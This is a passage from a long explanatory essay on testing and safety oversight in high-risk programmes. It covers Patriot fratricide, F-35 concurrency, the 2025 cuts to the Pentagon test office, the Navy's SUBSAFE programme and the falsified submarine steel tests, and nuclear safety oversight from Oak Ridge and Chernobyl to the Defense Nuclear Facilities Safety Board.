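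The board also found that Patriot batteries were often isolated. The communication links and software that would have let Patriots, radar planes and warships routinely share what they detected did not exist, though people tended to assume this sharing took place. A battery's closest contact was its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that connection was weak. Testing a Patriot by itself would not have revealed this problem, which appears only when several systems have to work together.

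The third failure was how the crews used automation. The Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, which would leave crews little time to consider each target. So the system ran largely automatically, and the army trained crews to trust the software. In Iraq, however, the crews faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and 4,000 friendly sorties, it would probably produce one false alarm or none, and a crew that always trusted it would almost always be right. With nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, the same software would produce about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its missile alarms. In the real war, the board describes Patriots engaging eleven targets, two of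 which were friendly aircraft.

Such rare errors are hard to find by testing. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. At that rate, an exercise with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2% chance of producing a shootdown, and testers would have needed about 60,000 flights for a 95% chance. But Mode IV failed often enough to show up in ordinary exercises, and anyone who took those failures seriously could have predicted shootdowns before one happened.

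There was a case for the automation. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board was confident that they destroyed eight and thought they probably destroyed the ninth. It called this a substantial success but still recommended giving operators more control, along with repairs to Mode IV and safe corridors for returning aircraft. More human control would have drawbacks in a heavy attack, and the board expected future wars to involve enemy missiles and aircraft at the same time.

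### The F-35 and concurrency

Few weapons programmes have had as much time for testing as the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon started the programme in 2001 and approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, more than ten years late. By then, the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, had already delivered more than 990 aircraft to the US and its allies, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024).

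This was possible because of concurrency, which means building a weapon while still developing and testing it. Some overlap is unavoidable, since testers need aircraft that resemble the ones pilots will fly, but the F-35 had much more of it. Part of its operational testing required a simulator that could reproduce modern enemy defences, and the simulator was years late. Testers ran the last 64 scenarios in September 2023. The test office issued a classified report in February 2024, and approval followed within weeks.

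By that time factories had been building the aircraft at or near the full rate for several years. The Pentagon had still complied with the law, because it did not formally approve full-rate production until the tests were over. This is a clear case of decoupling, since the approval no longer had much effect on how many untested aircraft were built.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has long criticised the F-35 programme, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the test report. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* lists the findings POGO could make out. The F-35 had failed all but one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintenance. Testers struggled to get four of six aircraft into the air. The air force version's gun missed its targets because of faults in its design and installation, and that version never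 flew a test sortie with its stealth features fully up to standard.

The office's overall verdict is blacked out, so the public can't tell whether it judged the F-35 effective. POGO found that in October 2024, seven months after the approval, the staff of some members of the armed services committees had still not seen any version of the report.

The cost of concurrency depends on what one counts. Inside Defense reported an official estimate of $1.76 billion for refitting early batches of F-35s, which covers only the fixes that the Pentagon expects to make. That is about 0.4% of the $442 billion that the Pentagon expected to spend on developing and buying the aircraft, and it seems a reasonable price for getting hundreds of them years earlier. But POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* calculates that 108 early air force jets, which cost about $14 billion without engines,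 would never be fully fit for combat unless the air force paid to upgrade them.

In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the F-35's cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned. When it asked for a change to the engine in 2013, programme officials decided that it was too late because the design and its checks were complete, even though full-rate approval was still 11 years away. The extra wear on the engines has added $38 billion to the expected lifetime cost, more than 20 times the refitting estimate.

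Concurrency also means that people fly aircraft before all their faults have been fixed. In December 2022 an F-35B crashed because of vibration in a fuel tube. The programme stopped accepting aircraft until March 2023, while engineers found the cause and a remedy, but hundreds of F-35s were already in service.

The same pattern has continued with the F-35's next upgrade. The programme's head called concurrency its "most critical challenge" in a statement to Congress (F-35 Joint Program Office, 2024). The military at first refused jets whose new computers lacked stable software, and Lockheed Martin had to park them. The Pentagon later began accepting such jets before the software was finished, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*. All 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

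Defenders of concurrency can argue that an aircraft in service reveals faults that no test would, and that engineers can repair most of them afterwards. This is often true of fighters, but the argument is weaker for a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

### What happened when the test staff left

The best evidence on whether testing helps when done properly comes from a period when the military did much less of it. In 2007 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board why so many weapons were failing their operational tests. The board's report, *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), found that about half of the programmes that had completed initial operational testing since 2000 were ineffective, unsuitable or both. Most of the problems were with suitability, above all reliability. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*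 (DiPetto, 2008) reports that as many as 80% of weapons in some categories were unsuitable.

From about 1980 until the mid-1990s, the armed services followed a practice called reliability growth. Engineers tested a system from the start of its development, fixed what broke and tested again. They aimed to build reliability into the design rather than set a numerical target and check for compliance near the end. Most programmes dropped the practice in the mid-to-late 1990s.

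The services also lost many of the people who had done the testing. Congress ordered cuts to the acquisition workforce in four successive years. Between 1991 and 2007 the number of soldiers doing developmental testing for the army fell from 1,836 to 61 and the number of civilians from 5,610 to 3,076, while the number of contractors rose by half. The air force cut its test staff by about 15%, and some of its organisations lost up to 60% of the engineers who supported programme offices. In 1999 the Pentagon broke up its central office for developmental testing.

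The timing supports the board's view that these changes did damage, but much else changed in the same years. Weapons came to depend on far more software, the military stopped using many of its technical standards, experienced engineers retired, and commanders wanted new equipment quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The board had no comparison group of similar programmes that had kept their testers.

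The navy offers a rough comparison because it cut its developmental test staff by only 10% and kept its own people running the tests. Systems were effective in 85.6% of 264 navy operational tests from 1999 to 2007, and suitable in 67.4%. Between 33% and 47% of the tests therefore involved a system that was ineffective, unsuitable or both, depending on how much the failures overlapped. That is better than about half, but perhaps not by much, and the two figures cover slightly different years and count different things. If cutting testers had been the main cause, the navy would probably have done clearly better.

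The board warned that "no amount of testing" could make up for a programme that had not planned for reliability from the beginning. It also found that officials usually knew about major shortcomings before operational testing began but rarely postponed it in response. More testers would not have solved that problem. The results also concern whether weapons worked and kept working, which is related to safety but not the same. They are good evidence that early, repeated testing by experienced people is valuable, but weaker evidence about how much of the failure rate came from losing those people.

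### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was less than two pages long. It gave the office seven days to notify the people losing their jobs and gave contracting officers seven days to end all contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

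Sources disagree about how many people worked there before. The office had 82 civilians according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The cut was therefore somewhere between 63% and 76%. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) starts from 89 authorised posts and shows where the office lost them:

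| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Half a year later the office had regained some posts, mostly for space and cyber, but the land warfare team was still only about a quarter of its former size. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025, before falling to just under four in January 2026.

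GAO's auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff who assess individual weapons said they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Ending the contracts also left them without access for about two months to test data that a nonprofit research institute managed for the office, and they had less space for classified work. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

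Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and it concerns what the office can do rather than any harm to troops. Any such harm may take years to measure, and a smaller office is less likely to notice it. Still, the loss of staff and data access is well documented.

Fast-track programmes may be the biggest gap. The Pentagon uses the middle tier of acquisition to field weapons sooner, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's list. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

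The acting director of the office (DOT&E), Carroll Quade, gave a different account in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had kept its objectivity and independence. He wanted to combine the separate rounds of testing by contractors, developers and operational testers so that weapons could reach troops faster. Some people who did not favour the cuts support that part of the plan. The Defense Science Board recommended more combined testing in 2008, and GAO has criticised Pentagon policies for failing to involve testers early. But involving testers earlier and in more of the work would seem to require more testers.

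Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, Democrats on the congressional armed services committees, had called the cuts "dangerous" by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Congress then passed a law requiring the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to do its job. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross complained that the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis justifying the reorganisation. The 1983 law protects the office's existence and duties, but it let Hegseth decide how many people would carry them out.

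Hegseth presented the order as a way to reduce bureaucracy, but GAO traced the F-35's recent delivery delays to parts shortages, manufacturing defects and unfinished hardware and software, none of which a smaller test office would fix. A government that wants to speed up a slow project may find it easier to remove evaluators than to fix a supply chain. In the toy model's terms, the order's cuts reduced *f*, the share of time people spend on evaluation, and probably *r*, the rate at which they find flaws, but left much of the delay *T* in place.

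By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website, including some that had been there for years. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Removing reports that anyone could have copied years ago gives little protection against this, though the worry is plausible because AI makes it much easier to piece together scattered details. The removal also makes the office's future findings easier to ignore. On 17 August POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the site, and posted links to copies.

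## SUBSAFE: a compliance programme followed by fewer submarine losses

The people who check the US Navy's submarines have more power than the Pentagon's test office, which can report that a weapon works badly but cannot keep it out of service. Under SUBSAFE, a certification programme begun in 1963, a submarine may not operate without restrictions until separate offices agree that its critical parts meet the rules and that the records prove it. The programme relies heavily on paperwork, yet the Navy has never lost a submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate, which makes it the best counterexample to the view that compliance does not produce safety.

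### The joints that inspectors had already tested

On 10 April 1963, USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people on board died. In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that nobody knows the exact cause, but he gave the Navy's best explanation (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

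*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air pipes seems to have frozen and blocked the flow.

During *Thresher*'s last stay in a shipyard, inspectors had examined 145 joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's 3,000 joints would have been substandard. If the sample was random, the true number was probably between about 250 and 600.

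The Navy let *Thresher* go to sea anyway. The inspections had taken place on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning they were not supposed to hold up the ship. A delay might well have saved the crew, because the inspectors had a method that worked and an alarming first result. They lacked the time to test the other joints and the authority to keep the submarine in the yard.

After the sinking, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, which reduced the danger while investigators worked and let the fleet keep operating. (The FAA imposed no comparable limit on the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash.) The investigators found faults in specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. They also found that records of work on critical parts were missing or incomplete. The Navy set up SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, 54 days after the accident, and issued its requirements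 that December.

### What a certificate requires

SUBSAFE aims to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Its rules apply only to the structures and systems that matter for those aims. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. In her chapter on SUBSAFE in *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour more practical and easier for people to accept.

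Within that scope, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact about a part or a job, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. The file for a pipe might contain a form for each weld, the results of tests on the joints, a pressure test, and the signatures of the people responsible. The Navy will not certify work without this evidence, however good the work is. SUBSAFE also does not use estimates of the probability of failure, because people usually can't verify them. That would rule out figures like the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave for the risk of losing a Shuttle.

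Certification lasts only as long as the Navy maintains it. Anyone who later works on a certified system must record the work and show that they restored the system properly. Crews and shipyards inspect critical parts at set intervals. Boeing also required a record when workers opened the door plug on the 737 MAX, but nobody made one, and no inspector noticed.

The Navy uses audits to catch such lapses. Some check a sample of one submarine's records and equipment before it goes to sea. Others check how a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's own headquarters does its work. According to Leveson, a typical team has 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths of them from other organisations in the programme. The auditors know the work well enough to recognise a poor job, and most do not answer to the managers they are checking.

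SUBSAFE also divides power between three offices. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. The technical authority also decides whether to accept parts that do not meet the rules. A third office runs SUBSAFE, carries out audits and can challenge the other two. The manager presents the final evidence in front of representatives of both offices, and Sullivan told Congress that any participant can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. At NASA, by contrast, the manager of the booster project could waive his own launch constraint.

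NASA knew about these differences before it lost *Columbia*. NASA (2002) praised the submarine programme's achievable requirements, its sparing use of waivers, and its separate office for checking compliance. The agency finished that report on 20 December 2002, and 40 Navy staff made a return visit to the Kennedy Space Center the following January, in the week *Columbia* launched.

### Losses before and after 1963

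Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, or one every three years. From then until WHRO (2023) reported on the programme, the Navy lost only one, USS *Scorpion*. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 20.

This comparison exaggerates the change, because losses had already become less frequent. Leveson lists 15 losses up to 1963 instead of 16, and gives the year of each:

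| Period | Length | Submarines lost outside combat |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1927 | 13 years | 7 |
| 1928–1938 | 11 years | 0 |
| 1939–1944 | 6 years | 5 |
| 1945–April 1963 | 18 years | 3 |
| April 1963–2023 | 60 years | 1 |

The years from 1945 to 1963 are a fairer baseline, with one loss every six years. But there have been only four losses since 1945, and if the yearly risk had stayed the same, there would still be about a 4% chance of at least three falling in the first 18 years. Even this calculation favours SUBSAFE, because the Navy created the programme in response to the loss of *Thresher*, so the period before it was certain to include a loss. Without *Thresher*, the chance of at least two of the other three losses falling in the early period is about 14%.

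Other things changed too. Nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones, and the Navy had fewer submarines after the Cold War. A count of losses per year does not account for the size of the fleet or its time at sea. Better designs and training could also have made submarines safer without SUBSAFE.

A collision in 2005 makes the claim that SUBSAFE reduced submarine losses more convincing. That January, USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and the bow was severely damaged, but the pressure hull did not flood, the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE exists to produce this result, but this is only one collision, and a strong hull design must have helped.

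SUBSAFE has probably prevented some losses, but nobody can say how many. Much of the published evidence also comes from people with a stake in the programme. Sullivan helped run it, and Leveson thanks a rear admiral and a Navy commander for much of her information.

### Why the Navy counts *Scorpion* separately

*Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board, did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy was trying to shorten overhauls because of the Cold War, so in 1967 its most senior officer approved a reduced overhaul for *Scorpion* and deferred the required inspections. Workers did not install the new emergency ballast system or the central controls for closing valves, both of which the Navy had judged necessary after the loss of *Thresher*.

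Sullivan's second reason for treating *Scorpion* differently was that SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss. A later study of the wreckage suggested that one of the submarine's own torpedoes had exploded inside it, though some people blame a Soviet attack.

Leaving out *Scorpion* is fair when asking whether any certified submarine has sunk, but less fair when comparing losses across the whole fleet before and after 1963, because the earlier figures include every cause except combat. If the Navy excludes a torpedo explosion after 1963, it should also exclude earlier losses that SUBSAFE could not have prevented.

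SUBSAFE may also have added to the pressure to skip *Scorpion*'s inspections. Leveson notes that the stricter standards had made critical parts, such as seawater piping, harder to get. Such shortages tend to lengthen overhauls, which leaves fewer submarines available. A safety programme that slows work can therefore give people a reason to bypass it. In 1967, the person who wanted the submarine back had enough authority to bypass SUBSAFE.

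### Slipping standards in the 1980s

Some people in the programme became less careful during two decades in which the Navy lost no certified submarine. The Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE in 1984 and set up an independent safety and quality office the next year. Audits found discrepancies, and several incidents involved SUBSAFE parts. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the programme, with more urgency after the *Challenger* accident. They found that people had become complacent, were lax about some aspects of the work, and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

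This looks like the start of the normalization of deviance, but the Navy noticed it before anyone died. Until 1986 auditors had looked only at individual submarines, but afterwards they also audited shipyards, contractors and headquarters every two years. Staff attend annual training, where they watch a film about *Thresher* and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The episode is good evidence for the audits, but it also shows that a decline in standards may not show up in the record of losses, since no certified submarine sank while standards were slipping. Standards may slip again. In The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013), Rear Admiral Duryea worried that so many years without a loss would make people complacent, and pointed out that new suppliers and employees constantly had to learn the standards.

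### The metallurgist who changed the results

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, and shipbuilders used its castings in hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified test results from 1985 to 2017 to hide that steel had failed. She did this for more than 240 batches, about half of the steel the foundry produced for the Navy.

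Many of the false results came from toughness tests at −100°F (−73°C). Steel becomes more brittle in the cold, so these tests were much harsher than conditions in seawater. The Associated Press's *U.S.: Company provided subpar steel for Navy submarine hulls* (2020) reports that Thomas told an investigator she might have changed the figures because she thought the temperature was "a stupid requirement". Her lawyer said she had made no money from the fraud, and prosecutors found no evidence that managers at Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, knew about it before May 2017. So the fraud depended on one trusted expert who thought she knew better than the people who wrote the standard, not on a company trying to cut costs.

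Thomas was about to retire when the metallurgist training to replace her noticed suspicious results and altered test cards. Bradken fired Thomas and told the Navy, but then hindered the Navy's investigation by suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company admitted this in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop a criminal charge after three years if Bradken kept to the terms. Thomas pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

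The Navy had to assess the risk to 30 submarines. By February 2022 it had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work, about a year's work for 25 engineers. It will also have to monitor some of the parts, at further cost.

Nobody has alleged that any of the hulls failed. KNKX's *Metallurgist from Auburn gets 2.5 years for faking tests* (2022) quotes a memo in which Thomas's lawyer argued that the Navy's own testing showed she had not put sailors at risk. But Naval Today quotes the judge saying that even after the Navy's investigation, "we don't know the full ramifications of this fraud." The tests were supposed to show that the steel would survive a collision or combat. Most submarines never experience either, so years of ordinary voyages provide little evidence that the steel was good enough.

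The fraud also makes SUBSAFE's record harder to interpret. Some of the evidence about the hulls of up to 30 submarines was false, yet none of those submarines sank. The Navy cannot credit their survival to steel that met its requirements. Perhaps the standard had a large safety margin, or no submarine ever needed the missing toughness.

Retesting the steel would probably have exposed the fraud, but checking more certificates would not have, because a false certificate looks the same as a true one. With half the batches affected, an auditor who retested five at random would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one with a false result. Retesting would have required spare metal from each batch, because toughness tests destroy the sample, but it would have taken far less work than the 50,000 hours the Navy spent afterwards. SUBSAFE requires verifiable evidence, but for 32 years nobody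 verified enough of the foundry's results to discover that some were false.

The paperwork did help once people became suspicious. Investigators identified the false results by comparing the foundry's internal records with the figures Thomas had certified. Without those records, the Navy might have had to treat every casting from the foundry as suspect.

### What other projects could copy

Leveson thinks that most of SUBSAFE could work in private industry, since private contractors already do much of the work on submarines. The power to stop a certification is probably the easiest part to copy because it does not depend on any technology, though it does need support from senior leaders. In 1967 the requirements did not take precedence over delivering a submarine, but Leveson writes that they now do, even when programme managers complain that they will be unable to deliver one.

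A requirement for physical evidence is harder to copy where no good test exists. The Navy can measure a weld or try to break a sample of steel, and it can test new technology the same way. MarineLink's *FMD Ships First-Ever 3D-Printed SUBSAFE Level 1 Component* (November 2026) reported the first 3D-printed part to qualify under SUBSAFE, a bent copper-nickel pipe fitting. Another printed fitting had gone through an underwater explosion test to support the approval.

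The short list of requirements may be the hardest part to copy. The Navy could keep its list short because the loss of *Thresher* had shown which failures mattered most, and every submarine has to keep water out. A similar list for the 737 MAX would have helped only if it had included the MCAS software, which Boeing was then describing as a small addition to an existing system. SUBSAFE is a way to make sure people deal with a danger they already understand, but the builders of a new kind of system might not know which dangers to list.

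## Secrecy and safety in nuclear programmes

The Navy wants everyone who works on submarines to know what can sink one, but a secret programme can't always be so open with its workers. Classification restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know, so officials sometimes decide whether the people closest to a danger may learn about it.

### Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb that physicists were designing at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Army did not tell most people at Oak Ridge what the uranium was for. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* what happened when people at the two sites had to talk to each other.

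Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist from Los Alamos, was visiting Oak Ridge when he saw workers wheeling around a container of uranium solution. He asked if they would handle it the same way once it was enriched. They saw no reason not to, because nobody had told them that too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and above a certain quantity, called the critical mass, the process sustains itself. In a factory, this would probably cause a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, but not an explosion like a bomb's.

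By Feynman's account, Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, or that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough in water.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had his physicists calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to present them. When Feynman arrived, he heard that the colonel in charge wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining why. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules unless they understood how the process worked. Using a line Oppenheimer had given him, he said that Los Alamos would not answer for the plant's safety unless the staff got a full explanation. The colonel thought for five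 minutes and agreed. After Feynman's explanation, the engineers began doing their own calculations and redesigning parts of the plant.

The account of these conversations depends on Feynman's memory some thirty years later, in a talk full of jokes in which he comes off well. Records of the wartime experiments support the background to his story. Enriched uranium from Oak Ridge began to reach Los Alamos only in late 1944. Until then physicists had to rely largely on estimates of the critical mass, and Oppenheimer wanted to hear at once if those estimates changed seriously. The records do not show how close Oak Ridge came to an accident during the war. But an accident did happen at an Oak Ridge plant in 1958, when enriched uranium solution ran into a drum and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived. The hazard was well known by then, so telling people about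 it had not been enough to prevent this one.

### The rule at Chernobyl

The colonel's first idea was to give people the rules without the reasons. Something close to this happened with the RBMK, the type of Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The main source on the RBMK's faults is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 findings.

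An RBMK is a huge block of graphite with vertical channels for fuel, cooling water and control rods. Graphite sustains the chain reaction by slowing neutrons, while water weakens it slightly by absorbing some of them. Control rods absorb many more. But most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When such a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water beneath it. Lowering the rod replaced the water at the bottom of the core with graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up before the absorber arrived. If nearly all the rods were fully raised, pressing the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power.

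In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant's first reactor damaged fuel and showed how unstable the design could be. Officials then added regulatory limits on the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, described the limits in Nuclear Engineering International. Below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. According to Dyatlov, staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought the limits were there to help them control how power was spread across the core, and did not realise that a safe emergency shutdown also depended on them. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the margin fell to about eight rods.

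Dyatlov had an interest in saying this, since he supervised the test that led to the Chernobyl accident and went to prison for it. But INSAG-7 also found that the plant's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, mostly because the organisations running Soviet reactors did not share information. The secretive ministry responsible for nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while a civilian power ministry ran Chernobyl.

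Secrecy explains less about why the rods were not changed. In 1983, tests at a new RBMK in Lithuania revealed the surge, and the chief designer's organisation told the other plants about it. The organisation said it would change the design but had not done so by 1986, and the precautions it recommended never reached the plants' operating instructions. INSAG-7 describes a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. This resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings more than what happened at Oak Ridge. The remedy was practical, since Soviet engineers modified the rods and added absorbers to the remaining reactors after the accident.

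The operators had also brought the reactor into a state that no procedure covered and no independent safety body had analysed. The rods may not have started the final surge. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 and the power alarms came three seconds later, but water may already have begun to boil at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed. Operators who knew the real purpose of the 15-rod limit would have been more likely to stop well before that point, but the reactor would still have had an emergency shutdown that could make things worse.

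Outsiders had trouble finding out what had gone wrong at Chernobyl. The Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented the official account in Vienna in 1986, stressing flagrant violations by the operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, many nuclear professionals abroad endorsed its main points. They had little choice but to rely on Soviet data. The IAEA revised its report after more information came out, but its advisers stood by their general conclusions about the causes.

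### The Drell panel

The people responsible for nuclear weapons in the United States had known about some of the weapons' weaknesses for years when three physicists with security clearances examined them for the House Armed Services Committee in 1990. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel, and the other members were Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Foster. They were not complete outsiders, since Foster had once directed Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the weapons.

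*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) examines how accidents such as a fire or a crash could set off a warhead's conventional explosive and scatter plutonium, or in the worst case cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers had already developed three protections: electrical systems that keep stray current away from the detonators, an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, and a metal shell that holds molten plutonium during a fire. Many weapons lacked some or all of them.

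The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) found that only about a quarter of the stockpile had the safer, less sensitive explosive, which had been available since 1979. This explosive is heavier for the same effect, and the military had given priority to missiles' range and the number of warheads they could carry. On the Navy's Trident II missile, warheads with the more sensitive explosive surrounded a rocket motor whose propellant could also detonate. New computer calculations also suggested that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely than people had believed.

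Before the panel reported, the government had already taken one type of missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers kept ready for take-off because of recent concerns about its safety. By 1995, according to a review in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, partly because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War made many of those retirements possible, so the panel deserves only some of the credit. The Navy kept the original explosive in the Trident II warhead.

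A British minister told the House of Lords that all three members of the panel had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). In a separate report for Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder pointed out that no American weapon had accidentally produced a nuclear explosion in 45 years, and called this record "perfect". But a moderate risk could easily have produced the same record, as with the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last. If the chance of such an accident had been 2% a year, there would still have been about a 40% chance of going 45 years without one.

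### A permanent safety board

The Drell panel disbanded after delivering its report, but Congress had already created a permanent body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), in 1988. The board advises the Secretary of Energy, whose department owns the sites that make and store nuclear weapons and materials. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) recounts that during the Cold War the government shielded these sites from independent oversight to maximise production, and that workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm.

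The board is supposed to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party. It had about 110 staff in 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), and kept inspectors permanently at five of the ten sites it oversees. The board publishes their weekly reports on its website. It can demand reports from the Secretary, who must accept or reject its formal recommendations in writing. The board cannot make rules, impose fines or order a shutdown.

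This has been enough to get some hazards fixed. The DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes a recommendation that led the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, to replace ceilings that might have dropped debris on nuclear explosives. The board's staff also noticed that new fire sprinklers at Pantex had cast-iron fittings, which tend to break in earthquakes. They had seen a similar problem at Los Alamos in 2016. In 2024 the board asked the department to warn every site, and its staff then checked designs elsewhere. Their questions led to the discovery of the same fittings in the design for a plutonium plant in South Carolina, and contractors removed them from it before any were installed. Agencies pick their best examples for budget requests, but these are specific and plausible.

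The Secretary can also reject the board's recommendations. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about protecting workers at a South Carolina site that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The board could only ask for yearly progress reports, and in 2026 the department missed the deadline for one.

The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. The board may examine how workers at Pantex take a warhead apart, but not whether the designers chose the right explosive, so most of what the Drell panel found would have been outside its remit.

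### The fight over access

Board staff need security clearances to see classified information, and the law allows the Secretary to refuse access only to people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties. The biggest disputes have not been about either of these grounds.

In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1 on how its employees should deal with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found several provisions inconsistent with the law. The order let officials withhold drafts and other documents written before a decision. It exempted facilities that the department classed as less hazardous, and defined "public health and safety" to cover people outside the sites but not the workers. Also in May 2018, officials stopped letting board staff watch the discussions in which experts at Pantex judge the safety of work on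 nuclear explosives, as staff had done for about 25 years.

The department argued that its old manual was out of date and had blurred the difference between an adviser and a regulator. Its laboratory directors had complained in 2017 that the board had become the de facto regulator of all the department's work, including work unrelated to national security. The Secretary said the order did not hinder the board. Congress sided with the board in December 2019, when it amended the law to confirm that the board oversees workers' safety and to strengthen its right to information. The department replaced the order in 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022.

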